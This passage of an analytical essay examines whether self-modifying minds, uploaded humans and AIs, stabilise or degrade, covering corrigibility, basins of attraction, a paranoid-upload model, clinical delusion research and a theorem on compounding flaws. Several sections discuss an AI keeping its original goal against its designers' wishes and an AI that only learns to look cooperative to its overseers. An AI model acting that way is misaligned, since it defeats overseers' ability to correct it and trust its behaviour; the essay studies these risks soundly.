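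However, you can repair the circle by dropping any one of the three preferences, and the two that remain give a consistent ranking. Depending on which you drop, your favourite city is Memphis, New York or Chicago. The need for consistency can't determine which one to drop, so something else in the mind must. Similarly, an upload who notices that he wants both to forgive his brother and to punish him could become consistent by giving up either wish.

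In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described a more ambitious kind of repair. His ideal was an AI that would act well even if all its programmers had been wrong about what acting well meant. If a later researcher found a much better theory of how to build a friendly AI, this one would be intelligent enough to redesign itself to match. He compared this to how people grow up. Children begin with simple rules for choosing between moral beliefs and later use those rules to choose better ones, favouring beliefs that are consistent, factually correct and free of obvious bias.

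His example was a planet where one party, the Dexters, insists on driving on the right, and another, the Sinisters, on the left. Both care about the rule because they want fewer accidents. An AI that starts out as a Dexter could count the accidents, find that driving on the left is safer, and switch sides without giving up its principles. It can correct itself because it has a deeper goal than the rule and can accurately check whether the rule serves that goal. If it cared about driving on the right for its own sake, the accident figures would give it no reason to switch.

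A flawed mind can repair itself only if some sound part of it can recognise the defect. That part may be a deeper goal, an ability to weigh evidence, or a wish to listen to other people. A mind with bad habits and a sincere wish to be fair can use that wish to correct the habits, but if its idea of fairness is warped, it will correct them to fit the warped idea. Yudkowsky also saw a drawback to openness to argument, and raised the possibility that an AI that takes philosophy seriously might have a more fragile morality.

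By 2025 Yudkowsky was arguing against the hope that AIs will repair their own goals. In the supplement, he and Soares contrast an AI that makes overconfident predictions about biology experiments with an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate predictions, so an AI that can fix its overconfidence probably will. But the second AI would judge a change to its goal by whether it leads to more giant cheesecakes, and so would have reason to keep the goal it has. It could do this while understanding that its designers had wanted something else, just as people understand that evolution shaped them to spread their genes and still don't devote their lives to donating to sperm banks.

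*Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of the supplement, adds that reflection could destroy an AI's good traits. An AI that starts with some curiosity might work out that it can calculate the value of information and no longer needs the impulse. Unless it had become attached to being curious, it would delete the curiosity as a clumsy shortcut. Minor accidents could also have large effects at this stage. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a single thought they had at around age six, and who doubt that the same thought would have come to them, or mattered as much, a few days later.

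This objection seems right about an agent that has a bad goal and nothing else to judge it by, but it is less damaging to an agent that was unsure of its goals from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that decision theory can represent such an agent. For example, someone who thinks he loves orange juice may learn that he dislikes most brands, and so change his estimate of what he values. An AI built like this would have a reason to correct its goals, as the Dexter had a reason to change sides. But if the designers chose the wrong evidence for the AI to judge its true goals by, it would change its goals to the wrong ones.

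The objection is also weaker when applied to uploads. Someone torn between revenge and reconciliation already has both wishes, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the kinder resolution is arguably more common among intelligent and wise people. But they deny that this holds for all minds. A serial killer who became cleverer and more disciplined would probably just be more dangerous. They also compare drug addiction to a series of self-modifications, each making the next more likely, and some people who start taking drugs are never willing or able to stop.

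A decent person who uploads his mind may start with better motives for repairing himself than a designed AI has, though his brain would be harder to edit safely.

### Basins of attraction

Some optimists think a self-editing mind only needs to start out sound enough to correct its remaining flaws. Their argument relies on the idea of a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same place. For example, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, but one released outside the rim rolls away. If good character has a wide basin, a mind that starts with moderate flaws will improve as it edits itself, and an occasional mistake will not matter much.

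The earlier equation for the size of a flaw, e(n+1) = g·e(n) + d, produces a basin, a range of starting flaws that don't run away, if a worse mind is also a worse editor. Suppose the amplification factor is g = 0.5 + 2e. With no new error, a flaw shrinks if it starts below 0.25 and grows if it starts above. After five edits, a flaw that starts at 0.20 has shrunk to about 0.06, while one that starts at 0.30 has passed the top of the scale. Any new error d makes the basin smaller.

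| New error per edit (d) | The mind recovers if its flaw starts below | Where the flaw then settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | No starting point is safe | It grows without limit |

*The formula for g is invented for illustration.*

The basin shrinks as the mind gets more careless, and it vanishes when the new error reaches slightly over 0.031. At that level, even a mind that began with no flaw would eventually be ruined. Anyone who claims that a basin exists therefore has to show both that the mind tends to correct itself and that its edits are accurate enough.

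Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, argued that certain ethical principles are attractors, meaning patterns that tend to arise in a system from many different starting conditions. He expected an AI that kept rewriting itself to lose specific rules, such as a rule against killing humans, and anything as messy as human moral feeling, but he thought an abstract principle had a better chance of lasting. He proposed Voluntary Joyous Growth, the principle of maximising happiness, growth and choice, where growth means an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He wanted to teach the AI this principle and also build it into the AI's ordinary thinking, so that acting on any other principle would go against the way the AI worked. For example, the processes that form new concepts would be rewarded for concepts that contained new patterns and were pleasant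 to think about.

His example of self-correction is compassion. If a large society lost its compassion, he suspected, it would collapse into anarchy and then into small tribes. Members of a tribe need one another to survive, so compassion would evolve again. This recovery requires a collapse and a new start under natural selection, though nobody has to notice that something has gone wrong. A single mind that had edited away its compassion couldn't recover it this way, because it would have no tribe in which compassion could evolve again.

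Goertzel described his view that abstract principles would survive self-modification as an intuition, to be tested on simple self-modifying AIs. He also thought that a lust for power was simple and abstract enough to persist, although he doubted that an AI would acquire one unless its programmers put it there. If he is right, abstract goals last whether they are good or bad. Voluntary Joyous Growth might also lead somewhere that many people would reject, because when two beings' choices conflict, it favours the one that produces more happiness and growth. Goertzel accepted that people who wanted to stay as they are would have no guarantee of being able to. If research showed self-modifying AI to be too dangerous, he was prepared to consider an AI with the opposite design, which would keep itself and humanity much as they are while people studied the problem slowly. He thought this kind of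 stability would be much easier to engineer.

A narrower argument applies to corrigible agents, which help their overseers correct them. Suppose an AI tries to do what its overseer wants but is somewhat mistaken about what that is. Even a rough understanding of the overseer is enough for the AI to realise that the overseer would like it to be less mistaken. When it edits itself or builds a successor, it will therefore aim for a version that understands the overseer better. An AI that had instead been given its own slightly distorted copy of the overseer's values would pass the distortion on, because it would see the distorted values as the ones to pursue.

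On this account, goal preservation is no longer an obstacle. The overseer has preferences about whether the AI protects its utility function, so an AI that serves him will let him change it. Omohundro treated agents with preferences about their own utility functions as oddities, but all corrigible AIs would have such preferences. Supporters add that the most important judgements are easy. An AI can predict without a detailed model of a person that he wants it to stop when he presses the off switch, or that he doesn't want it to lie to him.

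Critics reply that the AI may not be doing the correcting. One comparison is with a space probe that reprograms itself when it receives the right radio message. Engineers can fix the probe's software from many different states, as long as it can still receive their messages. But the improvements come from the engineers, not the probe, and if they send instructions that break the receiver, they can no longer correct it. It is also difficult to tell whether an AI is becoming more corrigible, since its overseers would need to know why it acted as well as what it did. If they judged only its behaviour, they would rate an AI that had only learned to look cooperative as highly as one that was cooperative.

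One response is to make helping the overseer the AI's own goal rather than a means to some other goal. An AI that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term aims may become an adversary as soon as it thinks the overseer is wrong about them. Under one proposed definition, a corrigible AI acts robustly to empower its overseer, which includes behaving well even when it is badly damaged or flawed. Achieving this would produce a wide basin of attraction, but the definition doesn't include a method for doing so.

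*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a more definite method. The AI predicts how much reward it would receive if it could block a correction without penalty. If it accepts the correction, it receives that predicted reward, so it gains nothing by resisting. A modified version extends corrigibility to any new agents the AI creates and prevents the AI from deliberately changing its goals. In two experiments in gridworlds (simple simulated environments made of squares), agents learned corrigible goals and behaved as intended. These agents are very different from a mind that can rewrite the process it uses to make such predictions.

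An upload who edits himself has no overseer unless he appoints one. He could give a few friends the power to approve or undo his edits, and if they knew him well, they might notice changes he had missed. But he would have to keep wanting their help. If one edit made him a little less willing to listen, he might regard their next objection as interference and take away their power.

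## The case that a paranoid mind stays stable and stays paranoid

An upload who has stopped listening to his friends could stay flawed without going mad. A flaw in how he judges evidence may be stable, because he would use the same judgement to look for faults in himself and find no reason to change.

### Methods that rate themselves best

An inductive method is a systematic way of turning evidence into degrees of belief. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis asked how anyone could choose a good one. To know which method is most accurate, we would have to know the facts we are trying to estimate. We can only estimate how accurate each method is, and we already need a method to do that. Lewis compared the problem to choosing between consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines.

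Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. A fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to learn whether crystal balls are reliable, and sees the word "Yes", has an immodest method. "Immodesty is too easy to come by," Lewis wrote, but he also argued that nobody can stably trust a method without it. If a rival is more accurate by the estimates of the method someone trusts, they should switch to the rival, and keep switching until they reach an immodest method.

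A person may think for years in a way he suspects is second-rate, because habits are hard to change. An uploaded mind could change its habits in an afternoon. If it ever stops searching for a better way to think, it will have settled on a method that is best by that method's own standards. That might be a fortune-teller's method.

Suppose the paranoid man puts the chance of a plot at 67%, while a level-headed colleague puts it at 5%. They agree to measure accuracy by squared error, the kind of measure Lewis discussed, where lower is better.

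| Who is estimating | Expected error of the 67% belief | Expected error of the 5% belief |
|---|---|---|
| The paranoid man | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| His colleague | 0.43 | 0.05 |

Both can do the sum correctly and in good faith, and both will keep the belief they started with.

Lewis also asked whether immodesty could narrow the choice. He took a family of methods from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that differ only in a number, λ, which measures caution. You add λ imaginary cases, spread evenly over the possibilities, to the cases you have seen, and use the resulting proportion as the probability. Suppose you have met one colleague and he was dishonest. With λ = 2, you add one honest and one dishonest colleague, and conclude that the next has a two-thirds chance of being dishonest. With λ = 0, you add nobody and become certain that the next one is dishonest.

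Using Carnap's measure of accuracy, Lewis proved that exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given evidence. When every case so far has been alike, that method is the reckless one with λ = 0. He thought this so unreasonable that he preferred to give up the measure. The result also depends on counting errors in situations that the evidence has already ruled out. If we ignore those situations, every method in the family becomes immodest, so self-approval doesn't distinguish the cautious methods from the reckless ones.

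This argument fits an agent with a single method better than a person. The paranoid man also has his memory, his affection for a few friends and some sense of what usually happens in offices. These can give him reason to doubt his suspicion even if it is internally consistent.

### A mind that takes failure as encouragement

A more extreme mind would expect the past to mislead it. Suppose you have drawn three red balls and six white ones from an urn, and know nothing else about the mixture. A standard rule adds one to each count and gives a 4/11 chance that the next ball is red. The more extreme mind would swap the counts first and get 7/11. That would be correct if the urn began with ten balls of each colour and you drew yours without putting any back.

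This mind can apply its rule to its own record of a hundred predictions, all of them wrong. The standard rule gives its next prediction a 1/102 chance of being right, or about 1%. The reversed rule gives it a 101/102 chance, or about 99%. The mind therefore treats its failures as a reason to keep the rule, and it would begin to doubt the rule only if its predictions started coming true.

We can't argue such a mind out of its habit by pointing out what has worked before, because it treats past success as evidence against a method. We don't have a neutral standpoint either, since we trust our reasoning largely because it has served us well, and we use the same reasoning to draw that conclusion. But we can expose each part of our thinking to tests it might fail, while relying on the rest.

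A creature that expected food to poison it because food had always nourished it would starve, so natural selection would have removed any brain that reasoned this way about everything. An upload who made himself expect the opposite of what had always happened would soon be unable to cross a room, so his mind would break down rather than become stable. People with self-protecting beliefs keep their ordinary abilities, and sometimes those abilities lead them to give up the beliefs. Religious believers who lose their faith usually start by noticing, while they still believe, that their prayers go unanswered or that two doctrines conflict.

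The paranoid man has a much narrower flaw. He misjudges only what other people intend. He still expects bridges to hold and the sun to rise, so he can live with his flaw for a very long time.

### How neutral events become evidence

Suppose he starts with a 5% belief that there is a plot against him, or odds of 1 to 19. To update on an event, he multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the event would be if the plot were real. A colleague closing a door or a message going unanswered is just as likely without a plot, so an accurate reader uses a ratio of 1 and stays at 5%. The man uses 1.2, or 1.4 if he edits himself to be "more alert".

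| Neutral events | Accurate reader (1.0) | Paranoid man (1.2) | After the "alertness" edit (1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 12% | 22% |
| 10 | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| 20 | 5% | 67% | 98% |

*Belief in the plot. The ratios are invented for illustration.*

The first closed door raises his suspicion only from 5% to about 6%, so he never feels that he has jumped to a conclusion. By the twentieth event, he can recite a long list of incidents that really happened.

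His flaw is the ratio, which produces the belief. If he leaves the ratio at 1.2, the flaw has an amplification factor of 1, even though his confidence in the belief keeps rising towards certainty. The alertness edit doubles the flaw, measured by how far the ratio exceeds 1. In the model of Tětek and colleagues, false beliefs alone do not compound, so the greater danger is that he will edit the habit that produces them.

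He has one way to catch the mistake by his own standards. If an unanswered message is evidence for the plot, a prompt reply must be evidence against it. If he thinks colleagues would ignore 60% of his messages if they were plotting and 50% if they weren't, each silence has the ratio of 1.2, and each prompt reply has a ratio of 40 to 50, or 0.8. If there is no plot and he gets ten replies and ten silences, his belief should fall from 5% to about 3%. He can reach 67% only by counting almost everything as evidence for the plot, for example by treating the replies as attempts to put him off his guard.

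A paranoid mind that searched itself for inconsistencies could find this inconsistency, but it could also remove it by deciding that competent plotters would behave exactly like innocent people. Every future event would then be equally likely with or without a plot, a likelihood ratio of 1. The mind would be consistent, and its belief in the plot would stay at whatever level it had already reached.

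### What keeps a persecutory belief in place

A persecutory delusion is a strongly held but mistaken belief that other people are deliberately trying to harm the person who has it. Freeman, Isham and Waite (2025), in *A counterweight model for understanding and treating persecutory delusions*, place it at the far end of a range of suspicion that runs through the whole population. Everybody has to decide whom to trust, though some people really are dangerous and nobody can guarantee complete safety. They argue that paranoia develops when these decisions lean too far towards mistrust. If they are right, the patients in clinical studies, who are much more ill than the mildly paranoid man, differ from him only in degree.

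Much of the theory concerns safety behaviours, the precautions people take against the harm they expect. A man who thinks that strangers will attack him might avoid their eyes, stay close to the door and leave early. When nobody attacks him, he can feel that he narrowly escaped, even after many safe journeys. *Automated psychological therapy using virtual reality (VR) for patients with persecutory delusions* explains that patients tend to credit their precautions for their safety and don't conclude that they were wrong about the threat.

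Freeman's group tested this in *Virtual reality in the treatment of persecutory delusions* (2016). Thirty patients spent half an hour among computer-generated passengers in simulations that included an underground train and a lift. The researchers encouraged half the patients to keep using their defences and the other half to drop them and find out what happened. Dropping the defences reduced conviction in the delusion by 22% compared with keeping them. The systematic review *Efficacy of immersive extended reality (XR) interventions on different symptom domains* describes the experiment as small and non-blinded.

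The pattern also appears in daily life. Schönig, Lincoln and Krkovic (2026), in *Safety behaviors maintain persecutory ideation in individuals with psychotic disorders*, gave smartphones to 64 people with psychosis and prompted them ten times a day for a week. People who had been using more safety behaviours than usual for them tended to report more persecutory thoughts at the next prompt, and those thoughts predicted more safety behaviours. Both links were weak, and something else could have caused them. A weak loop seems more likely to sustain a belief than to make it grow out of control, which is roughly what the stable-flaw position predicts.

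Arguing with a paranoid patient seldom helps. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Bayes for Schizophrenics*, describes a woman who hid shaking under her bedclothes because she believed the CIA was after her. His mentor told him not to dispute the belief, since she would only conclude that he was part of the plot. A plot that included her doctor would explain both her terror and his denial, while the claim that nobody was after her would explain only his denial.

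Alexander also reports a disagreement about what has gone wrong in such minds. It concerns patients who believe that an impostor has replaced their wife or husband. Brain damage has left them feeling nothing when they see the familiar face. The psychologist Max Coltheart and his colleagues suggested that a patient might reasonably suspect an impostor at first but then fail to take in the evidence against it. If the initial chance of an impostor were 1 in 100 and the missing emotion were a thousand times likelier with an impostor, the probability would rise to 91%. Ryan McKay objected that 1 in 100 is absurdly high. Starting from one in a million, the same evidence would raise the probability only to 0.1%, so he thought the patients must be ignoring how improbable the idea was at the start. An upload would need to know who was right before he edited himself, because making himself more responsive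 to new evidence might cure the fault Coltheart describes but could worsen the one McKay describes.

In *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021) tested a treatment based on the cognitive model. They recruited 130 patients who had held a persecutory delusion for at least three months. Psychologists gave half of them six months of therapy. They helped these patients with problems such as poor sleep and worry, then took most of them into situations they feared without their usual defences. The same psychologists befriended the other half, talking with them sympathetically, mostly about everyday things.

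Average conviction fell from 87% to 49% with the therapy and from 86% to 60% with befriending. After statistical adjustment, the therapy reduced conviction by about 11 percentage points more than befriending did, but after a year the difference had shrunk to about 8 points and was no longer statistically significant. About 51% of the therapy group and 35% of the befriended group ended treatment with more doubt than certainty, though that difference could be due to chance. The trial had no untreated group and admitted only people with high conviction, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Still, even entrenched paranoia can weaken a good deal when other people help.

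Patients also estimated how likely it was that they were mistaken. The average estimate rose from 19% to 48% in the therapy group, and this change statistically accounted for 94% of the therapy's extra effect on conviction. That figure may partly count the same change twice, because admitting that you may be wrong is close to being less convinced. Changes in safety behaviours accounted for only 11%. Patients in both groups gave up these behaviours to a similar extent, so the behaviours could hardly explain why one group did better, but they may have contributed to the improvement in both.

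Jenner, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How to Improve the Treatment of Persecutory Delusions*, reanalysed the trial and found that about a quarter of the patients who had the therapy went only from 98% conviction to 91%. These patients had also begun with a low opinion of other people. Another nine patients dropped from 91% to 17%, so near-certainty alone doesn't prevent improvement. Patients who resembled the unresponsive group but were befriended instead went from 99% to 76%. The groups were tiny and the analysis was exploratory, but a very suspicious person may need to trust somebody before he can test his fears.

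### The edits he would choose

These patients improved with help from people who had their own view of the world and whom the patients couldn't reprogram. The upload has already deleted his habit of second-guessing his suspicions, and with it much of the willingness to be wrong that grew during the therapy.

He might next make himself more vigilant, so that he notices forty neutral events where he used to notice twenty. If he still reads each one with a ratio of 1.2, his belief reaches 99%. This does as much damage as the alertness edit, even though he judges each event as he did before.

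Next he might trust his advisers less. Suppose he puts the chance of a plot at 67%, and a friend tells him there isn't one. If he thinks she would warn him about a real plot half the time, her denial halves the odds and lowers his estimate to 50%. If he suspects she is involved and would warn him only one time in ten, his estimate drops only to 64%. The less he trusts her, the less her next reassurance will change his mind. When she eventually gives up on him, he can count that as more evidence of a plot.

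His backups are the remaining check on his paranoia. A copy saved on his first day would put the chance of a plot at 5% and be horrified by what he had become. He could consult it or roll himself back to it. But the copy is stored on somebody else's computer, where staff could have tampered with it, and even if it is genuine, he will remember that version of himself as naive. One reader of *Bayes for Schizophrenics* recalled an experiment in which the psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three men who each claimed to be Jesus Christ. They quarrelled, and eventually each explained away the other two as mental patients or as dead men operated by machines. The paranoid man could explain away his saner copy in a similar way.

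He might keep the backup but never use it, or delete it so that nobody could restore him against his will. After deleting it he would be harder to repair and would feel safer.

### When suspicion stops the editing

A paranoid man might refuse to edit himself at all, because every edit gives somebody a chance to interfere with his mind. The tool may contain hidden code, the technician may be lying, and someone may have deliberately given him the idea of making the edit. If he refuses for these reasons, his paranoia will stay as it is.

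If a memory upgrade would gain him 10 points and sabotage would lose him 1,000, he should refuse the upgrade when the chance of sabotage is more than about 1%. If he thinks plotters would tamper with one edit in ten, he will refuse once he puts the chance of a plot at about 10%. With a ratio of 1.2, he passes that point at the fifth neutral event. He then stops editing, so the ratio never rises to 1.4, and after twenty events he puts the chance of a plot at 67% instead of 98%. His belief in a plot still grows after he stops editing, but he no longer gets worse at judging evidence.

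His paranoia would also protect him from the breakdown that may follow from rewriting an evolved brain too often. A trusting upload might accept twenty risky improvements while the paranoid man accepted none. But he would just as firmly refuse the edits that could cure him.

This argument's weak point is that he may refuse edits selectively. He could turn down everything other people suggest and still make himself more watchful, because being unprotected frightens him more than the edit does. Patients with persecutory thoughts do both. In the study by Schönig and colleagues, avoidance was the most frequent kind of safety behaviour on average, but 84% of participants also used defences within situations, such as keeping a lookout for persecutors. Refusing an edit is a form of avoidance, and an edit for alertness is a way of keeping a lookout. So if he suspects only other people, he will probably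 keep making the edits that harm him most. He would stop altogether only if he also suspected his own thoughts.

### Flaws he would gladly lose

A flaw that a mind disowns can grow faster than suspicion does. In *Going Loopy*, an essay he labelled "wild speculation", Alexander described how a panic attack escalates. Fear makes the heart race, the sufferer mistakes this for a heart attack, and the new fear makes his heart beat faster. Knowing about a flaw may sometimes strengthen it too. Alexander wrote that his dislike of noise became much worse after a roommate pointed it out and he began to think of himself as sensitive to noise.

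But someone having a panic attack wants it to stop, so an upload with this problem would probably weaken the feedback loop behind it as soon as he could. Studies of deliberate personality change mostly concern unwanted traits like this one, since few people volunteer to give up a suspicion they think is correct.

The two kinds of flaw can also occur together. In the Feeling Safe trial, an assessor and each patient identified the relevant problems together, and the patient then chose which to work on. Half of the patients completed the part on self-confidence, 44% the part on worry and 31% the part on sleep, but only one of the 64 completed the part on reasoning. Yet worry and bad sleep help to sustain persecutory beliefs, according to Freeman, Isham and Waite, so patients could weaken the delusion by treating problems they were happy to admit to.

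A paranoid upload might reduce his paranoia by accident. If he deleted his insomnia and turned down his worry just to feel better, he could find a month later that his colleagues seemed less sinister. But he might also lose the worry and keep the belief. He would then be calm, well rested and still certain that his colleagues were plotting against him, without the distress that might have led him to ask for help.

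## Which imperfections grow with repeated self-modification

The paranoid man misreads what other people intend, and when he is frightened he edits himself in a hurry. Tětek and colleagues proved that, in their model, the damage from poor choices, like his hurried edits, can grow with every edit until nothing of value remains. The damage from false beliefs, like his misreading of other people, stays within the same limit however many edits the agent makes.

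### Four imperfect agents

Tětek and colleagues borrow the model in which an agent acts on the world and picks its next policy at every step. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 each time. It can switch to any policy without penalty, so it could become a completely different agent at any step.

The agent counts a reward n steps ahead γⁿ times as much as one now, where γ is its discount factor. With γ = 0.9, as for the chess-playing AI, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as one now, and a reward fifty steps ahead counts about 0.5% as much. The most the agent can earn, and so the most it can lose, is again 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

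Each imperfection except wrong discounting has a maximum size, ε. A near-optimizer has the right goals, beliefs and discounting, but its choices fall short of the best available by at most ε, measured in discounted utility over its whole future. An agent with wrong goals misjudges the utility of each step by at most ε. An agent with wrong beliefs gives probabilities for its next observation that are off by at most ε. An agent with wrong discounting uses a smaller γ than it should, so it cares too little about the future. These last three agents plan perfectly given their mistaken goals, beliefs or discounting.

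Tětek and colleagues measure the damage at step t as the value the agent stands to lose from then on, after it has run and edited itself up to that step. They do not discount this loss back to step 1.

| Imperfection | Worst-case loss | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) | 0.01 | about 0.1 | about 1 | 10 |
| Wrong goals | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
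| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

*Losses out of a possible 10, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. "Min" means the smaller of the two amounts.*

Poor choice is by far the mildest of these flaws at the start, but the loss it can cause multiplies with each step. This loss can overtake the loss from wrong goals at step 30 and the loss from wrong beliefs at step 50, and by step 67 the agent can lose everything. This makes poor choice a compounding flaw. Wrong goals and wrong beliefs are constant flaws. If the agent edits itself once per step, poor choice has an amplification factor of up to 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and the constant flaws have a factor of 1.

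### How an almost perfect chooser can ruin itself

Suppose a series of edits will cause the agent a loss of δ from step t onwards. At step 1, the agent discounts that loss to γ^(t−1)·δ. A near-optimizer may overlook a loss of up to ε, so it can accept the edits whenever γ^(t−1)·δ is no more than ε. δ can therefore be as large as ε/γ^(t−1).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, complete ruin at step 67 is a loss of 10 when it happens, but only 0.0096 when discounted to step 1. A near-optimizer can tolerate that, but it would have to avoid ruin at step 60, which is a loss of 0.02 when discounted to step 1.

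Tětek and colleagues built a simple agent that comes close to this worst case. It can choose a good action worth 1 or a bad action worth 0, and at every step it hands over to a successor. With these numbers, the first 66 versions choose the good action and every later version chooses the bad one. Judged from the start, the whole sequence scores less than 0.01 below the maximum, so the agent counts as a near-optimizer.

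This agent performs perfectly for 66 steps and then fails completely. During those steps, its discounted future loss grows because the failure is discounted less as it gets closer.

If ε is ten times smaller, ruin can still come only about 22 steps later. Even an agent that never overlooks more than a millionth of a unit could lose everything by step 154.

A near-optimizer can overlook an unlikely harm as easily as a distant one. For example, an edit might make the agent choose the bad action forever if a certain event happens at the first step. If the event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected loss is about 0.009, so a near-optimizer may accept the edit. For the paranoid man, the event might be a power cut that he would mistake for an attack. He would lose nearly everything if the power went out, which the theorem allows because it limits only the expected loss.

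The theorem requires the agent to be near-optimal only at step 1. If every later version also chose within 0.01 of the best, the loss could, by definition, never exceed 0.01. An agent that couldn't edit itself could also follow a fixed plan to behave well for 66 steps and badly afterwards, but the comparison with such agents assumes that they stay near-optimal in every situation. The result is therefore mainly a warning about edits that make later choices worse. It should worry an upload who makes five edits to his patience much more than one who makes a hundred edits to his colour vision.

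### Why wrong goals and beliefs do not compound

An agent with wrong goals misjudges each step by up to 0.01, so with γ = 0.9 it can misjudge a whole future by up to 0.1. When it compares two plans, it might overrate one by 0.1 and underrate the other by 0.1, and so pick a plan that is worse by 0.2. For example, if one action is worth 1 and another 0.98, but the agent rates both at 0.99, it might take the worse action forever and lose 0.02 at every step. After a thousand edits it would still lose at most 0.02 a step, because it never switches to a policy that does worse by its own standard, and that standard is never off by more than 0.01.

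Wrong beliefs do more harm because prediction errors add up over the steps of a plan. If an agent's probabilities are off by one percentage point at each step, its forecast can be off by almost 10 points after ten steps and by about 63 after a hundred. Tětek and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step until a disaster occurs and nothing afterwards. One action is safe and the other has a 2% chance of causing the disaster, but the agent thinks both carry a 1% risk. If it takes the dangerous action every time, it loses about 1.5 of a possible total reward of 10. These errors build up within each plan but do not get worse from one self-modification to the next.

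However, the theorem assumes a limit on the error, and an agent's error can grow through bad learning alone. The paranoid man's belief in a plot rose from 5% to 67% over twenty neutral events, without any edits to himself. If his predictions were off by ten percentage points instead of one, the formula would allow a loss of about 9.5 out of 10. A flaw can therefore be ruinous from the start, even if it never grows.

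In this model the agent rewrites its policy but keeps the same rule for turning experience into beliefs. That rule may also change. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* finds that when agents can enlarge the set of theories they can adopt, general guarantees that they will learn hold only if there is a fixed limit on how flexible those theories can become. An upload who let himself believe in ever more elaborate plots could find one to explain any record of closed doors and prompt replies, and more evidence might never correct him.

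### Impatience

The near-optimizer declines faster when it discounts the future more heavily, because it gives later losses less weight. Its possible loss grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step, so it rises by about 11% per step when γ = 0.9 and doubles when γ = 0.5. In the table, ε is one-thousandth of the most each agent could lose, so that the comparison between agents is fair.

| γ | Most the agent can lose | ε | Step by which it can lose everything |
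|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | 67 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.1 | 689 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 | 6,906 |

In slides about the work, Tětek and colleagues called exponential discounting "the culprit" and asked for alternatives to it. Whether the decline is a problem depends on whose standards we use. Judged from step 1, the near-optimizer never loses more than 0.01. If it cares that little about step 67, nothing has gone wrong by its own standards. The decline matters if the designers used discounting as a shortcut, perhaps because planning for the distant future was too hard to compute. It also matters to anyone who shares the agent's original goals and will still be around at step 67, as an upload presumably hopes to be.

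More patience is only a partial solution. A patient agent is less likely to overlook the eventual effects of an edit, but it relies on longer forecasts, so errors in its beliefs can do more harm. With γ = 0.99, the limit on the loss from beliefs that are off by one percentage point rises from 1.65 out of 10 to 99.5 out of 100. Tětek and colleagues noticed that adjusting the discount rate can sometimes improve the overall guarantee for an agent with several flaws.

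Using the wrong discount factor is also a constant flaw, but it can be enormous. Suppose the right factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9. The agent then gives the first seven steps about 52% of the total weight, so it prefers seven perfect steps followed by nothing to seven empty steps followed by perfect ones forever. Under the correct factor, that choice gives up about 93 of 100 units of value to gain the other 7. The worst possible loss is about 87 out of 100, whether or not the agent can edit itself.

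### Suspicion with and without haste

If the paranoid man chose his edits perfectly by his own standards, editing would not make his false suspicion grow. He would still lock his door, eat lunch alone, and miss out on some friendship, but his edits would not add to that loss.

An edit that made him more "alert" would have him read each neutral event with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 instead of 1.2. If he believed 1.2 was correct and chose perfectly, he would refuse the edit, because by his own estimate it would make him overreact to closed doors. He would also refuse an edit that made him naive, since he would expect either change to make his judgments less accurate.

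He makes the edit anyway because he is frightened and being more alert feels safer. He doesn't work out how it will affect him in two months. This is a failure of choice, the kind of flaw that can compound. He then judges the next edit with the higher ratio, and if the extra fear also makes him discount the future more heavily, the decline can speed up.

The theorem does not describe this interaction. It adds up the separate losses from each flaw, so at step 45 the man could lose about 1 through poor choice, 0.2 through wrong goals and 1.65 through wrong beliefs, or nearly 2.9 in all. His suspicion would probably do more than add its own loss, because it would lead him to make careless edits that nearly all made him more suspicious. A hasty man without strong suspicions might make himself more trusting one week and less trusting the next, so his mistakes would partly cancel out.

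His friends might therefore do better to argue with him about his haste than about the plot he believes in. He could agree to wait a month before each edit, and to write down how he expects it to affect him over the next ten years, without admitting that he is wrong about anyone. Believing he has clever enemies even gives him a good reason to avoid rash decisions.

### Changing the assumptions

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, groups the theorem with other results that hold only under their own assumptions. The most important of these is the focus on the worst case. Tětek and colleagues say that not every near-optimizer will do as badly as their formula allows. When they considered random errors in an agent's goals, the expected loss in one simple environment was 0.05, a quarter of the worst case. They gave no such average for near-optimizers.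 We therefore know from the theorem that a slightly careless agent could ruin itself, but not whether a typical one would.

The exponential growth disappears if something limits the harm each edit can do. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for AI systems that improve themselves, assumes such a limit and concludes that expected drift grows at most in proportion to the number of improvement cycles. For example, if every edit could add at most 0.01 to the loss, 67 edits could add at most 0.67 instead of 10. The paper also claims that drift grows only with the square root of the number of cycles when quality is as likely to fall as to rise. That looks like a mistake, because the calculation adds up the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, so gains and losses can't cancel.

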